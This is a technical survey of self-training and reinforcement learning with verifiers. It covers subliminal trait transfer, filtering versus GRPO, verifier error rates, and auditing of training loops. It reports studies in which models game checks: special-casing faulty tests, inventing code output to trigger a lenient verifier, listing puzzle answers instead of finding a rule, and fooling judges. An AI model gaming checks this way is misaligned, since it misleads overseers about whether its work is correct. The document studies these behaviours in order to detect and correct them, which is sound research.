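Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even after those outputs are filtered. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter removed any output that contained anything other than numbers. After they fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining outputs, it named cats as its favourite animal more often than before. The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same model, but generally not when they started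 from different ones. This suggests that the signal is a statistical pattern tied to the model's parameters rather than a hidden message that any reader could decode.

The effect proved fragile when Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them, which uses less compute than updating all the weights. The rank of the correction limits how complicated it can be. In one test, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA.

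The transfer also depended on the prompt. Qwen models have a default system prompt, a standing instruction that gives the model's name and maker. When Nief and colleagues trained the student with this prompt and tested it without the prompt, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. Some animals never transferred, and neither did any trait they tried with Llama 3.1. The scoring was also rough, as it looked for the word "wolf" but counted "wolverine" as well.

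The title of their paper somewhat overstates the evidence. Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent effects with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so nobody outside the company can tell whether LoRA explains those results.

Self-training automatically meets the condition of a shared starting model, because the model that generates the data and the model trained on it have the same ancestor, whether each round continues from the previous model or restarts from the original. A filtered loop may therefore pass on traits that its filter can't detect. This is an inference, because these experiments used a single student and a teacher with a deliberately added trait, not repeated rounds of self-training.

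Transmission also requires a difference between teacher and student. In the first round of a simple loop, they are the same model with the same prompt, so the student has no new trait to pick up. A difference can arise if the developer samples with a special prompt and leaves it out of the training data, or if a later model has acquired a quirk and its outputs are used to retrain the original model. Using the same prompt for sampling and training removes the first source of difference.

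### Perfect labels that still increased test-gaming

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) tested whether a model could learn to game tests from data that contained no gaming. Gaming here meant writing a program that passes by treating particular test cases as exceptions instead of solving the problem. In this experiment, a special prompt used during sampling caused problems.

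Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, coding problems with the test cases included. One test in each problem was wrong, so an honest program would fail it. During sampling, a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it did so 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and used another language model to remove any that still gamed the tests. They also read many of the solutions and removed two or three more, which left 146 examples.

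They then deleted the system prompt from the examples and fine-tuned the same model on them. On new problems from the same collection, the model gamed the tests significantly more often than before training. When they kept the system prompt in the examples, gaming fell, as expected from training on honest solutions.

Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the reasoning. Half of the accepted traces mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a note that one was wrong. In one trace, the model's reasoning covered working around a faulty test, but it then wrote the correct program. Once the prompt is removed, training on such traces teaches the model to reason about passing tests without being asked to.

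An example with invented numbers shows how this could outweigh the honest endings. Suppose a model considers gaming on 5% of problems and goes through with it half the time, so it games 2.5% of them. After training, it considers gaming on 30% of problems and goes through with it 20% of the time. It now games 6% of problems, even though it is more likely to resist the idea when it considers it. A model that already considers gaming on 90% of problems has little room to consider it more often. If the share of those problems on which it goes through with gaming falls from 50% to 20%, gaming drops from 45% of all problems to 18%.

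The results with other models fit this account. Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned several OpenAI models on the examples from GPT-4o-mini. Gaming rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already gamed tests often. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more gaming than training with it. Because the data affected models other than the one that generated it, the researchers concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal, though subliminal learning may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini.

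One reader of the post doubted that a language model judge could have found all the gaming. Azarbal replied that the team had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed. Another reader suggested that filtering had left mainly problems that were hard to game, so the closest the model could come to gaming was talking about it. Sampling ten solutions per problem reduces this bias, because even problems that are easy to game usually yield one honest solution. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post noted that the filter itself makes training differ from testing, even when the problems come from the same collection.

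The most useful test not yet run is to train on the programs without the reasoning. If test-gaming still rose, the reasoning text could not be the whole explanation. Several readers asked for this test, and Azarbal agreed it would be valuable. The post's evidence comes from one coding task and its multiple-choice variant, and the researchers say this mechanism almost certainly didn't cause the test-gaming seen in leading models at the time.

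The labels were also perfect only at identifying gaming, so the filter could still accept programs with ordinary mistakes. The team published ten accepted examples chosen at random, and one of them has such a mistake. The task is to count how many swaps of neighbours are needed to sort a list of 0s and 1s. The reasoning correctly describes counting the 0s to the right of each 1, but the program counts those to the left. For the list 1, 0, it returns 0 when the answer is 1.

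Self-training methods often remove a prompt between sampling and training. STaR, for instance, leaves its hints out of the training examples, so the model practises presenting an answer it was given as one it worked out. Zelikman and colleagues found that the hints improved accuracy on common-sense questions, so the practice can be worthwhile. But an answer check can't detect habits that come from the missing prompt.

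The same mechanism might also be useful. Azarbal describes a method that reverses the prompts. The model produces its outputs under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on them under more permissive instructions.

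## Using the verdict as a reward instead of a filter

A filter uses the verifier's verdict to decide which outputs the model trains on. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verdict as a numerical reward that the training algorithm tries to increase. For a single training step, both uses can produce the same update.

### One step in common

Corrêa and colleagues prove this with a short calculation. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model produces output y for problem x, and let the reward r be 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 if it rejects it. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. That direction is the gradient

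∇E[r] = E[r ∇log π(y | x)],

where E is the average over problems and sampled outputs. With N samples, of which the verifier accepts N₊, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ rᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | xᵢ) = (N₊/N) × (1/N₊) Σ ∇log π(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where the sum on the right runs over the accepted samples only, because a reward of 0 removes the others. Without the factor N₊/N, the right-hand side is the direction that fine-tuning takes when it raises the average log-probability of the accepted outputs. The two steps therefore point the same way and differ only in length. If the verifier accepts 200 of 1,000 samples, the REINFORCE step is a fifth as long at the same learning rate.

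The calculation assumes that the filter keeps every accepted output. If it instead keeps one per problem, chosen at random, then by the same algebra the average step raises the logarithm of the solve rate p. This multiplies each solved problem's contribution by 1/p, which is 2 at a solve rate of 50% and 100 at 1%, so hard problems get more weight.

The match also holds only for the first step, because after that the accepted samples come from an older version of the model. Corrêa and colleagues trained on their traces twice per generation and mixed traces from several generations. They show that an old trace acts as if its reward were the old model's probability of producing it divided by the current model's. A trace that the old model wrote 4% of the time and the current one writes 1% of the time counts four times as much as a fresh one, apart from a constant. They still call this a special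 case of REINFORCE, but the "reward" now depends on the model as well as the verdict, and it moves the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

When samples come from an earlier version of the model, a developer can correct for this by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the earlier one, and capping the ratio. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) added this correction to a filtered loop for a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 52.3% to 56.1%. Without the cap, accuracy was lower than with no correction.

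### Group relative policy optimization

Most RLVR methods also push rejected outputs down. The best known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same problem and gives each an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

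The validator accepts two of the four candidate plans for the earlier three-block problem and rejects the other two. Treated as a group, the plans have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Each valid plan therefore gets an advantage of +1 and each invalid plan gets −1. A filter would train on only the two valid plans. Under either method, the shorter valid plan gets no preference unless someone adds a rule or a reward for length.

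If only one of the four plans were valid, its advantage would be +1.73, and each of the others would get −0.58. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four passed or all four failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. With a filter, the model would keep training on a problem it always solves, unless the developer removed that problem.

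### What the rejected outputs add

With a reliable verifier, GRPO usually beats filtering, but by how much depends on how the developer runs the filter. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared the two on counting problems with exact integer answers, using a four-billion-parameter model. Both methods had the same 100 training problems of mixed difficulty and 19,200 samples. The original model solved 67.3% of the test problems, the model trained on filtered samples 69.6%, and the GRPO model 78.8%. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each version of the filter and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of the filter probably doesn't explain the gap.

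The difference came mainly from hard problems. On the hardest third of the test, the original model solved 29%, the models trained on filtered outputs solved at most 30%, and the GRPO model trained on mixed problems solved 58%. But when the original model had 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, it solved 98, about as many as the GRPO models did. GRPO had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, which fits the pass@k evidence in the earlier section.

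Xiong and colleagues found a much smaller lead for GRPO. It scored 56.3%, 0.2 points above their corrected filter, and on a smaller Llama model the gap was 0.8 points. One likely reason is that they sampled from the current model throughout training, whereas Chaudhry's main filter was applied to samples drawn from the original model at the start. When Chaudhry ran three rounds of filtering on a selected set of problems, the extra rounds recovered 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead there.

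Chaudhry's filter also kept every distinct correct solution, so only 595 of its 7,961 examples came from hard problems. When *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge code, keeping every correct response gave a score of 51.2, while keeping at most five per problem gave 67.2. A similar cap might have narrowed Chaudhry's gap too.

Negative examples also need care. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's advantage over a plain form of REINFORCE to GRPO skipping problems where every sampled answer is wrong. The plain form gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so on those problems it made every answer the model had tried less likely without indicating a better one. Training only on correct answers improved the model faster at first, but the outputs soon lost variety and GRPO overtook it.

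### Errors that depend only on correctness

An imperfect verifier weakens the reward by an amount that is easy to calculate if its errors depend only on whether the output is correct. With a false positive rate f and a false negative rate m, a correct output earns 1 − m on average and a wrong one earns f. The gap between them is

J = 1 − f − m.

A perfect verifier has J = 1. Statisticians call J Youden's index.

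Suppose f is 30%, m is 20% and the model's solve rate is 40%. Correct outputs get an average reward of 0.8, wrong ones get 0.3, and the overall average is 0.5. A correct output is therefore 0.3 above the average and a wrong one 0.2 below it, compared with 0.6 above and 0.4 below with a perfect verifier. The errors halve the learning signal, as expected when J = 0.5. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which errors can change, but here the change is small (0.50 instead of 0.49).

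Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what follows over many steps:

- If J is above zero, correct outputs earn more and the model improves. Errors slow it down, but in theory it ends up at the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier.
- If J is zero, correct and wrong outputs earn the same on average, so the model drifts without improving.
- If J is below zero, wrong outputs earn more and accuracy falls towards zero. This would happen if a verifier accepted 70% of wrong programs and 50% of correct ones.

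In the group's experiments on Python programming, the predicted change appeared at J = 0. Training time is limited in practice, though, so a slower run usually ends with a lower score. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same experiments the model reached 20.8% with a clean verifier. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, so J doesn't fully capture the difference between the two kinds of error.

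J > 0 is equivalent to f < 1 − m, the condition under which a filter makes its data cleaner. Repeated filtering can also recover from purely random errors. With the error rates from the earlier example (f = 2%, m = 10%), a solve rate of 0.5% would rise to 18% after one round, 91% after two and 99.8% after three, if every retrained model exactly copied its accepted set. This requires the verifier's errors to be independent from round to round, but most real verifiers repeat the same errors.

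### Errors the model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes a controlled test of repeated mistakes. The researchers trained models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that was exact except for errors they had inserted on purpose. Random errors struck any output with a fixed probability. Systematic errors depended on something in the output, such as a particular word. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems, with one sample counted at a time:

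| Checker used in training | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
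| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the verifier accepted a random half of all wrong answers, Qwen3's score fell by about three points. The model lost its ability to do the task when the verifier accepted every answer containing "python", even though few answers contained the word at first.

The two trigger words had different effects because the model used them in different ways. It earned the reward for "Certainly" by starting its output with the word, then mostly did the sum correctly. Soon almost every output passed, so the reward gave little further training signal. It earned the reward for "python" by writing code, making up the code's output and giving that as the answer, so training reinforced a habit that produced wrong answers.

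The outcome also depends on how common the habit is at the start. The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases, including "reason step by" and "let me verify", which both tended to appear in worse-than-average answers. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of outputs, and rewarding it left a final accuracy of about 2% because the model began repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" appeared in only 5.9% of outputs. It disappeared as correct answers became dominant, and accuracy reached 89%. The "python" error did not harm an instruction-tuned model that never wrote that word during training.

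A checker with a lower error rate can even do more damage. Halving the range of accepted near-misses, so that it covered only answers on one side of the truth, reduced the checker's initial error rate but produced worse models. The one-sided rule probably taught them to guess consistently high or low. In another test, the "python" error worked only half the time, and the models no longer exploited it.

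Systematic false negatives did less harm because the model could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo3 added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

These triggers were artificial, but models can also exploit a verifier that has no planted errors. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of trains and has to find the rule that decides which ones go east, such as carrying a red car. The checker tested only whether the model's answer sorted the given trains correctly. Some models passed by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. GPT-5 Nano did this on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. The checker worked as written, but its specification didn't require the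 rule to apply to other trains.

Helff and colleagues found no such answers from models they believed were trained without RLVR, but two of the OLMo models trained with it also gave none. Their training experiment is better evidence of the cause. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, one with the original checker and one with a stricter checker that renamed the trains before testing the rule. With the original checker, the reward and the stricter score diverged around step 250 and were about 3.5 points out of 10 apart by step 500. No gap appeared in the copy trained with the stricter checker.

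### Why studies of noise disagree

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) seem to contradict these results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on short Python tasks and deliberately reversed some test results. When they reversed all the results for a group of samples, with a probability of up to 20% per group, performance fell by less than one percentage point on average, though the uncertainty allows for a loss of nearly three.

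This kind of error is unusually mild. Reversing every verdict in a group reverses every advantage, so if it happens with probability q, the average learning signal shrinks to 1 − 2q of its original size, or 60% when q is 20%. It has no effect on a group in which every sample is wrong, because the rewards change from all 0 to all 1 and the advantages stay at zero. Reversing only one verdict in such a group of four gives a wrong output an advantage of +1.73. Plesner and colleagues found that errors in individual samples were worse, lowering the best score from 0.900 to about 0.86 at an error rate of 10%. Replacing the tests with a language model judge gave 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter one.

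Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the model had no fixed mistake to learn. Gupta and Joshi contrast this with a study that replaced the answer key with the model's own wrong answers, in which accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, by up to 9.8 points. They conclude that separating random errors from systematic ones resolves most of the apparent contradictions.

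The training setup explains some of the rest. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), random errors lowered performance by up to 30.7 points. But Gupta and Joshi note that those runs had a fixed length, penalised the model for moving away from its starting point and left out a standard cap on large updates. In a short test, restoring the cap recovered about six points.

A model cannot always exploit a verifier's repeated errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied ordinary unit tests that missed real bugs. The tests rewarded wrong programs throughout training, but the share of such programs did not grow. The missed bugs were concentrated in particular tasks, so the model probably had no single trick that worked everywhere.

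Some of this damage may be predictable. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain access-control decisions by naming the facts that had determined them. They could compute the right explanation exactly, so they knew the true score at every step. One faulty verifier checked that the named facts were sufficient but didn't penalise irrelevant ones, so the model learned to pad its explanations. Its reward reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact verifier instead raised the true score to 0.87. Another faulty verifier checked only whether the model had stated the right decision. The model nearly always did, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught it nothing.

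Before training, the team measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it tended to score too high or too low. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted which kind of failure would occur, although the amount of damage varied between replications. However, the test explanations included padded ones, and a developer who hadn't thought of padding could have missed the problem.

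### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows f and m, the training algorithm can compensate for them. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces the reward r with

(r − f) / (1 − f − m).

With f = 10% and m = 20%, an accepted output gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct output passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1. A wrong output averages 0. These averages equal the rewards a perfect verifier would give. The correction has to bypass GRPO's normalisation, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it exactly. The correction divides by J, so it becomes unstable when J is small.

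The forward correction requires only m. It multiplies the gradient of each accepted output by m and that of each rejected output by m − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct outputs and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J, for wrong ones. The model therefore learns by moving away from wrong outputs, which it cannot do if a filter has discarded the rejected samples.

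In a test with artificial errors that depended partly on formatting, uncorrected training lowered a small model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. The gains were smaller with a real rule-based checker. Cai and colleagues estimated m during training by sending some of the rejected answers to a small language model, then applied the forward correction. This added 1.4 to 2.4 points on four models. Simply accepting the answers the language model approved did worse than the original checker on three of the four.

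These corrections treat all accepted outputs alike, so an exploit that always passes gets the same credit as a correct answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against exploitable errors. They also report that the forward correction failed on wrong answer keys built from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a correction for exploits that an audit has already found. When the audit had covered only a small part of the problem, the model still exploited the verifier heavily.

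Using an exact verifier occasionally works better. In the decimal experiments, using one every ten steps largely repaired the runs that had levelled off, but preventing the "python" collapse required one every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Choosing between the filter and the reward

When the verifier is fast and close to exact, using its verdict as a reward usually raises accuracy more than filtering does on problems the model solves only occasionally. A plan validator with a well-tested domain file is one such verifier, and in the planning study described earlier, training with VAL's verdict produced large gains in the training domains. The advantage comes partly from fresh samples and partly from rejected outputs, so a developer who prefers a filter can recover some of it by running more rounds and capping the number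 of examples per problem.

Which method is more practical depends partly on how long a verdict takes. In Chaudhry's comparison, both methods used the same number of samples, but GRPO drew them from an updated model at each of 300 steps, so training had to wait for sampling and checking 300 times. If a verdict takes an hour in a physics simulator or requires a person, filtering is much easier because the developer can collect all the samples, check them in parallel and train afterwards. Filtering also produces a fixed dataset, which the developer can recheck after fixing a bug in the verifier.

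Exploitable errors are a stronger reason to start with a filter, although a filter doesn't prevent them. Suppose a model can solve half of its training problems, and 1% of its samples on every problem contain a trick that always passes. On the solvable problems, another 10% of samples are correct. If the developer draws 200 samples per problem and keeps one accepted output at random, about half of the dataset will contain the trick, because nothing else passes on the unsolvable problems. But the developer can read 20 examples before training and will almost certainly notice the trick. With a reward, the model may have updated hundreds of times before anyone looks at its outputs, and the reward curve will show only improvement.

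No published experiment seems to have compared the two methods using the same exploitable verifier, so the claim that filtering is safer rests on this reasoning. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) comes closest, finding that better unit tests for programming problems improved the results of both methods. But its filtering experiment compared verified programs with random and incorrect ones, while its reward experiment compared two sets of tests, so the results can't show whether weak tests do more harm to filtering or to rewards. A fair comparison would give both methods the same flawed verifier and the same number of samples, then score every output with an exact verifier, as Arunkumar and colleagues did for rewards alone.

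Until someone runs the experiment, a cautious approach is to filter for a round or two, read a random sample of what passed, repair the verifier, and only then use its verdict as a reward. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training also went from filtering to rewards, and the "apply?" proofs still passed the verifier, so people need to keep reading samples after the switch.

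## Auditing a filtered training loop

A training loop can log every problem, sampled output and verdict, along with the acceptance rate in each round. The acceptance rate only counts the verifier's verdicts, so the developer needs an audit to find out how many of them were wrong. A developer who sees acceptance climb from 80% to 95% will probably conclude that the model is improving, but the verifier could also be accepting more wrong outputs.

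### One log that fits three worlds

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin) examines what can be learned from such a log. It sorts a model's outputs into correct ones, wrong ones that the verifier accepts, and ones it rejects. The acceptance rate counts both the correct and the wrongly accepted outputs, so it can rise while the share of correct outputs falls.

For example, a model plans parcel deliveries across a river, and the PDDL file lists both a bridge and a tunnel as open. The validator accepts plans that use either route and rejects those that leave out the loading step.

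| | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted plans that use the bridge | 40% | 60% |
| Accepted plans that use the tunnel | 40% | 35% |
| Rejected plans | 20% | 5% |
| Correct plans if both routes are open | 80% | 95% |
| Correct plans if the bridge is really closed | 40% | 35% |
| Correct plans if the tunnel is really closed | 40% | 60% |

The log contains only the first three rows, which are the same in all three worlds. With the bridge closed, wrong plans grow from 50% to 63% of the accepted set, so the number of correct accepted plans falls even though the filter accepts more plans overall.

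Training on rewards can add to such a shift. In the paper's simplest case, with one problem and one output of each kind, the more common accepted output becomes even more common relative to the other. A filter that keeps every accepted output avoids this on average, but one that keeps the shortest plan would favour the bridge if that route takes fewer actions.

### What the log cannot settle

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on any method that uses only the log. The first is that no monitor can reliably tell whether the filter has accepted any errors. A monitor that raises an alarm in 70% of runs when the bridge is closed will also raise one in 70% of runs when both routes are open.

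Identifying the errors is just as hard. Even a developer who knows that one route is closed can't tell from the log which one it is. For any accepted plan, any labelling method will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

The third limit is that no automatic correction is guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct outputs rarer. For example, discouraging plans that use the bridge helps if the bridge is closed, but does harm if the tunnel is closed instead.

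The proof compares two runs that differ only in which accepted outputs are actually correct. Both start from the same model and use the same random choices, so they sample the same first output, receive the same verdict and make the same update. Every later step is identical for the same reason. The proof requires only that training use no feedback other than the verdicts. The paper is about rewards, but the argument applies equally to a filter.

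The theory assumes a fixed verifier, a fixed set of problems and no false negatives. Allowing false negatives doesn't weaken the limits, because it only adds possibilities consistent with the log. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, doesn't weaken them either, because it restricts how far the model moves but provides no information about which direction is right.

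However, the limits apply only to guarantees that must hold in every situation consistent with the verifier's verdicts. An auditor who knows something about the task that the verifier doesn't check can still find errors. For example, anyone who knows that the bridge is closed can search the log and count the plans that cross it. Reading samples works for the same reason.

### What audit labels add

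In the example, driving one van to the bridge would settle the question. Moya and colleagues use labels from such checks to correct the training itself. From audited outputs, their program estimates which change to the model's parameters would produce more errors that the filter accepts. It removes the part of that change that would affect acceptance, then applies the reverse of what remains. If it audits only a quarter of the accepted outputs, it counts each error it finds four times, which keeps the estimate right on average but makes it noisier.

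They tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, and the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. The model had seen demonstrations of both honest work and copying before reinforcement learning began. These are the average test results after 20 rounds, over five runs:

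| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO without audits | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO, auditing every accepted output | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, auditing half | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs took an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. A simpler correction, without the step that protects acceptance, reached 98.4% with full auditing. That step mainly sped up early progress.

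Choosing which outputs to audit at random probably matters a great deal. In the paper's simulations, auditing a small, fixed set of outputs left many accepted errors in place. In the language model experiment, every accepted output had a chance of being audited.

The experiment was also a favourable test, with one task, exact labels and a single trick that appeared in every prompt. A real verifier may have many rarer errors, and 72 audits could miss most of them. In a filtered loop, the developer can use the labels more directly, to repair the verifier and rerun it on the stored outputs.

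### Choosing what to audit

Tests run before training, even automatic ones like those in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), can't replace an audit, because the model may later produce outputs that nobody thought to test.

An audit needs separate samples of accepted and rejected outputs. The accepted sample shows what share of the training examples are wrong, and the rejected sample shows which correct solutions the filter discards. Together they give the verifier's error rates. Suppose the verifier accepts 4,000 of 10,000 outputs, and the audits find that 6% of the accepted outputs are wrong and 5% of the rejected ones are correct. The verifier has accepted 240 of 5,940 wrong outputs, a false positive rate of 4%, and rejected 300 of 4,060 correct ones, a false negative rate of 7%.

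Each sample should include plenty of hard problems. In the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues, models passed the checker without finding a general rule 40 times on the ten easier levels and 458 times on the ten harder ones, so an audit of only the easier levels would have missed most of these cases.

If hard problems make up a larger share of the audit sample than of the dataset, the overall error estimate has to weight each group by its share of the dataset. Suppose the accepted set has 9,000 outputs from easy problems and 1,000 from hard ones, and the auditor checks 150 of each, finding 3 and 45 errors. The error rates are 2% and 30%, so the estimated rate for the whole set is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. Dividing the 48 errors by the 300 outputs checked would give 16%.

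Audits must also continue through later rounds. Helff and colleagues found no such shortcuts from OLMo-3 32B in 1,000 puzzles, but 13 from OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training for longer. Corrêa and colleagues warn that a validator's biases may accumulate across generations.

### Choosing a stronger judge

The best audit method depends on which fault the developer suspects. A second validator or an extended test suite may be enough for some faults, but a developer who suspects a mistake in the PDDL file needs an expert or a trial in the real setting.

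In one of the train puzzles, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule but actually listed individual cars by name. A quick read may miss this, but renaming the cars and running the rule again exposes it at once.

Several language models used as auditors provide less information than the same number of independent auditors would. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent judges. They also describe a training run in which the model's outputs came to fool both the judge that supplied the reward and the stronger judge meant to assess the result. Language models are still useful for finding suspicious cases. In one study, an automated auditor flagged all six runs in which the model had exploited its judge. But in another, a detector for coding agents did poorly on exploits that depended on what the code meant,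 even when it compared ten attempts at once.

An audit can also show which test suites to repair. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Gupta and Joshi report that checking 16 samples per task predicted where the tests would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the problem.

### How many outputs to check

If an auditor finds 12 wrong outputs among 200 accepted ones, the best estimate of the wrong share is 6%. The Wilson method, which works well for small percentages, gives a 95% confidence interval of

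(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where r is the share found, n is the sample size and z is 1.96. With r = 0.06 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10%. An accepted set of 10,000 could therefore plausibly contain anywhere from 350 to 1,000 wrong examples.

An audit that finds no errors only sets an upper limit on the error rate, as with the 60 successful plans earlier. If all n audited outputs are correct, the limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence. So 300 correct outputs give a limit of about 1%, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

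These calculations assume that the outputs are independent, so it is best to audit one output per problem. Errors on the same problem tend to cluster. If an audit covers n outputs, with k per problem and a correlation of c between their errors, the effective sample size is n / (1 + (k − 1)c). At the correlation of 0.53 reported earlier for a rule-based checker, 200 outputs from 25 problems give about as much information as 42 outputs from different problems.

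Comparing rounds takes even larger samples. If the share of wrong outputs doubles from 3% to 6%, two samples of 200 would typically contain 6 and 12 errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a developer would need to audit about 750 outputs in each round. Smaller audits can still detect large changes, which exploitable errors often cause.

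### When to stop the loop

The clearest reason to stop is that acceptance keeps rising while audited correctness stays flat. For accepted outputs, audited correctness is the acceptance rate multiplied by the share of them that the auditor finds correct. If acceptance rises from 40% to 55% while that share drops from 95% to 70%, audited correctness only moves from 38% to 38.5%. Gupta and Joshi report a more extreme case, in which the model's own majority answer served as the answer key. Reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

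Such a gap doesn't always mean the model has got worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. Stopping the loop gives someone time to check whether the model has got worse.

Outputs that suddenly become alike are another warning sign. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which a language model judge accepted. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty outputs. A script can easily count how many accepted outputs are unusually short or start with the same words. Some uniformity is harmless, as in SiGPlan, where plans are supposed to get shorter.

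A gain that disappears under a second verifier is also suspect, as in the training run where Helff and colleagues saw the original reward diverge from a stricter score. The second verifier has to differ in a way that affects the suspected trick, for example by renaming objects or rewording the output.

Gains should also hold on new problems. When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on a newer competition, AIME 2025. One disputed explanation is that the model had already seen MATH-500, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of their text. Training on the same number of unfiltered outputs can help expose this kind of false success.

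Average scores can hide losses on particular problems, which comparing results problem by problem would reveal. With one label-free method, accuracy on single attempts stayed flat or rose even though the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their verifiers in enough detail for anyone to reproduce the errors, so they propose a reporting protocol. It is meant for RLVR, but most of it also suits a filtered loop. The table lists the main items, with examples from planning research:

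| What to report | What planning studies disclosed |
|---|---|
| Verifier's name, version and settings | Corrêa and colleagues name VAL but not its version |
| Both error rates, measured on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training | Corrêa and colleagues give neither |
| A trusted score alongside the verifier's | Verma and colleagues check the model's written states separately during training |
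| Results with one attempt and with many | Gieselmann and colleagues use 10 and 1,000 samples, but not one |
| Several training runs | Corrêa and colleagues average three and give the spread |
| A baseline without useful verdicts | Corrêa and colleagues run the loop unfiltered |
| More than one model family | Verma and colleagues use Llama 3 and GPT-4 |
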